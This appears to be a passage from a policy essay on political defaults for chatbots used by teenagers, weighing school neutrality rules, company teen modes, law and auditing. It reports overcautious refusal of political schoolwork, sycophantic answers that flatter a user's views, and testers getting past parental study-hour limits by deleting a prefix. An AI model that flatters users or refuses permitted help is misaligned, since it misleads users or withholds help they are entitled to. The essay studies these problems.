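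English teachers can also balance their lessons over time, spending several weeks on socialism and later turning to conservatism. A chatbot can't count on a teenager returning to the topic, so it has to include the main opposing views in its first answer. There are also no other students to disagree. By Reinhardt's reasoning, a conversation with one teenager is like a class in which everybody agrees, so the chatbot should supply the missing views.

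The English duties apply to schools, not companies. When a school brings in an outside organisation, the school remains responsible for what pupils hear, and the department advises teachers to review any resource before using it. A teacher can read a worksheet in advance, but not every answer a chatbot might give. If a pupil uses the same chatbot at home, nobody has a duty under sections 406 and 407 to ensure that its answers are balanced.

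### What companies do for minors

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its general policy on model behaviour. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and be transparent. ChatGPT is supposed to take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Politics is not among these topics, and the general rules still apply to teenagers, so they should get the same political default as adults.

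OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for this age group in August. The teen version includes Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving solutions, and reminders that can redirect a student who seems to be taking a shortcut with an assignment. These features could change how teenagers encounter politics, though they weren't designed for that purpose. If a student asked for a finished page on the minimum wage, ChatGPT might offer to work through the question with them.

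The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found that students could skip the tutoring simply by choosing "Show me the answer", and could leave the study hours their parents had set by deleting a short prefix from their message. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and receives some of its funding from AI companies. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s, mainly because of failures involving mental health.

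OpenAI gives users the teen version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if its age-prediction model estimates they are under 18. The model uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they have stated. If OpenAI is unsure, it treats the person as a minor and lets adults prove their age. But the institute's testers found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

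Age prediction can also misclassify adults. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are teenagers. If the system flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 adults as under 18, more than half of the 170 people in the teen version would be adults, and 20 teenagers would be in the adult version. If the teen version refused to discuss politics by default, those 90 adults would go without its help before an election. Giving balanced explanations would do them little harm, which is a reason to prefer that default while companies have to guess people's ages.

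Other companies have restricted minors' access instead. Anthropic limits Claude.ai to adults, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its companions. Excluding minors avoids the need for a teenage default only if the company knows which users are minors.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its developer's aims, so a company could break it without intending to. But its conditions are strict. A chatbot that urged a lonely 14-year-old towards political violence might meet them, but one that left out an argument about the minimum wage almost certainly would not, even if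 it did so for every teenager in Europe.

US state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. The law sets no standard for political answers, and a state that tried to set one would have to contend with the constitutional protection of companies' speech.

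Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and content restrictions, and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Much of that would suit politics too, since requiring developers to publish how a chatbot treats political questions would restrict speech less than requiring the chatbot to answer them in a certain way.

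Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from pornography, encouragement of self-harm, abuse based on race or religion, and other listed content, but the list does not include ordinary political slant. A chatbot company therefore has no equivalent to an English school's legal duty to present minimum-wage policy fairly to its pupils.

China regulates the politics of chatbots' answers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent minors from relying on it too much. Separate regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, encourage content that promotes the same values and patriotism. The rules treat a shared political direction, which section 406 guards against, as a form of protection. A chatbot that followed these rules would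 share the main features of the Chinese textbooks that changed students' views.

### Six possible defaults

A developer could adopt any of the following defaults, and some of them work together.

| Default | Harm it addresses | Cost to learning and access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules as for adults | None specific to teenagers | None | Audits find that many models still lean under adult rules |
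| Refusal | Slanted or flattering answers on any topic it covers | High, because much schoolwork is political | No trials of what teenagers do next |
| Balanced explanation without an opinion | One-sided answers and voting advice | Low, if it does not treat settled facts as open | School practice and tests on adults |
| Questioning tutor | Accepting or copying an answer without thinking | Takes more time and effort | Classroom research, but not on chatbots and politics |
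| Parental settings | Content or tracking a family objects to | Can cut a teenager off from other views | No trials on political attitudes |
| No memory or inferred identity in political answers | Answers tailored to a teenager's presumed politics | Low, if the chatbot still knows the student's school level and country | One small audit of adults' accounts |

Keeping the adult defaults for teenagers would be the simplest choice, and it would be enough if those defaults were fair. But any slant in them would carry over to teenagers, who may be less able to spot it.

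A developer that wants its chatbot to refuse political questions must decide which questions are political. Users rarely ask whom to vote for, so refusing only those requests would deprive them of little help and do little to limit the chatbot's influence. To prevent slant in history and economics answers, the chatbot would also have to refuse questions about the New Deal and rent control, which would make it useless for much of Ruth's schoolwork.

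Teenagers whom a chatbot turns away may also go to worse sources, such as TikTok or a chatbot with fewer safeguards, like Gab's Arya. Or they might lose interest, like the Beijing students who had free access to foreign news and hardly used it. No study has measured which happens more often, so this objection to refusal is plausible but untested. Refusals can also serve political interests. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. If a company builds a general refusal for minors, governments can press the company to extend it.

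Balanced explanation comes closest to the English rules and preserves most of the educational value. Claude's answers were mostly even-handed in the LessWrong test, so current models can often explain issues this way. Balance can mislead if the chatbot invents a second side to a settled question, but the English guidance avoids this by separating the facts of climate change from policy choices. Someone at the company still has to decide which facts are settled, and may make the economics teacher's mistake. Publishing those decisions would at least let others challenge them.

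Younger teenagers may need simpler answers. The Department for Education warns that some pupils are too young to tell contested views from facts, and suggests that schools might teach younger pupils more general factual content. A chatbot could also give a 13-year-old more general factual answers without avoiding the subject, although an age estimate that can't reliably tell adults from minors is unlikely to tell 13-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

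A tutor that asks questions leaves more of the thinking to students. According to Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry in universities, Hess and McAvoy found that students in the best discussion classes were much more likely than those in lecture classes to stress the importance of considering other views before deciding. But the researchers did not assign students to classes at random, and those in the discussion classes had classmates to argue with. OpenAI reports promising early gains in student performance from tools like Study Mode, but higher marks don't show that a tutor makes students' political judgements more independent.

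Questions can also steer a student. A tutor that asked Ruth what would happen to small restaurants, then to prices, then to teenagers looking for a first job would have led her towards one side without making any claims. Most audits score the views expressed in a chatbot's answers, so they might miss this. Auditors would need to check which considerations a tutor's questions raise.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that a parent can link to a teenager's account with the teenager's permission, switch off memory or chat history, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI does not describe a political setting. Such a setting might let a parent block political questions or choose which side the chatbot takes. Letting parents choose the side would be worse, because parents already pass on many of their political views, and the chatbot would repeat those views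 while appearing to be an independent source.

Parental control can also keep teenagers from exploring views they have good reason to explore. A girl who doubts her family's position on gay rights might lose the only place where she felt able to ask about it. McAvoy draws on the philosopher Amy Gutmann's principle that neither the state nor any group within it should use education to prevent people from rationally considering competing ideas of a good life. On that principle, parents could reasonably turn off memory or limit hours of use, but not choose the chatbot's politics.

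Leaving memory out of political answers addresses sycophancy. A developer could have a small model check each question and, if the question was political, withhold the user's stored profile from the model that wrote the reply. Judging by the Princeton audit, this would change most answers only slightly, but it might prevent an occasional outright voting recommendation. The chatbot could still take into account that Ruth was in tenth grade in the United States, since this would make its answer clearer without revealing her politics. It would have to ignore her religion, race and parents' restaurant.

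This protection has two gaps. The checking model might not classify a question about the New Deal as political. The protection also would not stop the assistant's answers from being influenced by opinions a teenager expressed during the conversation itself, which seemed to influence ChatGPT more in the Vanderbilt audit. To prevent that, the developer would need to train the assistant to give the same facts and main arguments whether a user agreed or disagreed with those opinions.

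On present evidence, balanced explanation without memory is the best combination for teenagers. It deals with both slant and tailored answers, and it still helps with homework. A tutoring mode would also be useful for students who want one or whose teachers ask for it.

### Which party is right on immigration?

Suppose a 15-year-old boy asks ChatGPT which American party is right on immigration. Under a refusal default, it would reply that it doesn't compare the parties and suggest that he ask a teacher or read the news. This would protect him from any slant in the chatbot, but if everyone he knows supports the same party, he would probably hear only that party's case.

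Under a default of balanced explanation, the reply would first state that the question is partly about facts and partly about values. It would describe each party's position in words its own supporters would accept, including many Republicans' emphasis on border enforcement and many Democrats' emphasis on legal status for people who have lived in the country for years. It would then report research findings on wages, crime and public spending, including those awkward for one side, and note where researchers disagree. Finally, it would explain, without picking a side, that the choice depends on how much weight Daniel gives to enforcing the law, protecting low-paid workers and helping people in danger.

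A questioning tutor would first ask Daniel which part of immigration he meant. If he chose asylum, it might ask what a fair system owes someone fleeing violence, and what it should do when officials can't verify a person's story. It would supply facts as he needed them. Daniel might end up with better reasons for his view than he would get from reading an explanation, or he might give up after the second question because he wanted a quick answer.

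The tutor would also learn more about Daniel's opinions. A sycophantic model could agree with each answer he gave, and by the fifth question it might be helping him defend his first reaction. An explanation carries less of this risk because the model can finish it before he expresses any view. For a short question like Daniel's, it would be better to explain first and then offer to discuss one of the disagreements with him.

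### The problem with eighteenth birthdays

Ghitza and colleagues found that political events matter most from ages 14 to 24. A default that applied only to minors would cover just the first four of those eleven years. A student who turned 18 in October would lose its protection shortly before voting for the first time.

Developers could avoid this by making the main protections part of the adult default. Fair treatment of open questions and limits on inferred identity remain just as useful after 18, and adults who wanted a chatbot with a declared political slant could still choose one. Refusing to discuss politics would be much harder to extend to adults, who need information to vote.

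The rules for minors could then be narrow and mostly cover who may override the default. Teenagers should be able to ask for a one-sided essay, since debate practice requires it. English law also allows pupils to argue for partisan views in debates and mock elections, according to the Department for Education. But a business offering a homework app to 14-year-olds should not be able to instruct the chatbot to favour a party without telling users. A developer could block that instruction for every app aimed at minors without estimating anyone's age.

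### Warnings before a conversation

A warning would try to make users more critical of the chatbot's answers without changing the answers themselves. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 American adults. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that language models can make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". The others read no warning.

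In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions from a long-running American election survey. The chatbots argued against the participant's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of 37% to 59%.

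In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one. That helps developers, who can't know in advance which way an unintended slant will lean. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

The general warning reduced the shift modestly, by about 1.8 points out of 100 in the housing experiment and 3.2 in the other, where the margin of error just included zero. Both experiments measured attitudes immediately after one conversation. Some participants may have reported less change because the warning made it embarrassing to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them. A follow-up weeks later would help show whether the warning had changed what they thought or only what they reported.

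The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas Ruth would mostly meet omissions and choices of emphasis. She would also see the notice hundreds of times and might stop reading it. If it kept working, it might make her doubt accurate answers as well as slanted ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at telling the two apart, and they recommend studying how to reduce harmful influence without losing the benefits of accurate information.

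A warning about possible slant is easy enough to add that it is worth trying with teenagers, perhaps only when a conversation turns to a disputed question. It would be most useful if it suggested an action, such as asking for the best argument on the other side. But it would shift some of the work of detecting slant from the company to a 15-year-old, so developers should still make the default itself fair.

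### Checking what teenagers receive

Companies could publish how their chatbots should treat political questions from minors, which user information the chatbots may use in their answers, and when either changes, so that outsiders can judge these defaults. OpenAI has begun to include tests for under-18s in its reports on new models, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It could also test political questions from school subjects and publish the results in those reports.

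Independent auditors would still need to check the product itself. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran prompts on test accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched. It used more than 4,000 prompts in the comparison. Auditors could test political answers the same way, for example by asking about the minimum wage from teenage and adult accounts before and after a model update.

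They would need many answers, because a chatbot's replies to the same question vary. A common rule of thumb for the number required from each kind of account is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference they want to detect, in SDs of the chatbot's answers. This gives them an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. To detect one of 0.12 SD, about the effect of memory in the Princeton audit, they would need about 1,100 answers from each kind of account. With only 100 from each, they would probably miss it.

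New accounts can also give misleading results. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no parental alerts, but they did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. If political answers also depend on past conversations, auditors should build up accounts over several weeks, giving some a conservative family, some a liberal one and some no political clues. They could then ask each one the same homework questions and compare the facts and arguments in the replies.

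Test accounts can't show how often real teenagers ask about politics or what they believe afterwards. Researchers could learn more from privacy-protected data on actual conversations, through arrangements like Anthropic's pilot, and from surveys of teenagers who agree to link their answers to their chatbot use. Companies could make both this research and test-account audits easier by promising not to suspend auditors' accounts and by letting outside researchers choose the questions. If a company could veto a study of its own political slant, it would be hard to tell why no findings had been published.
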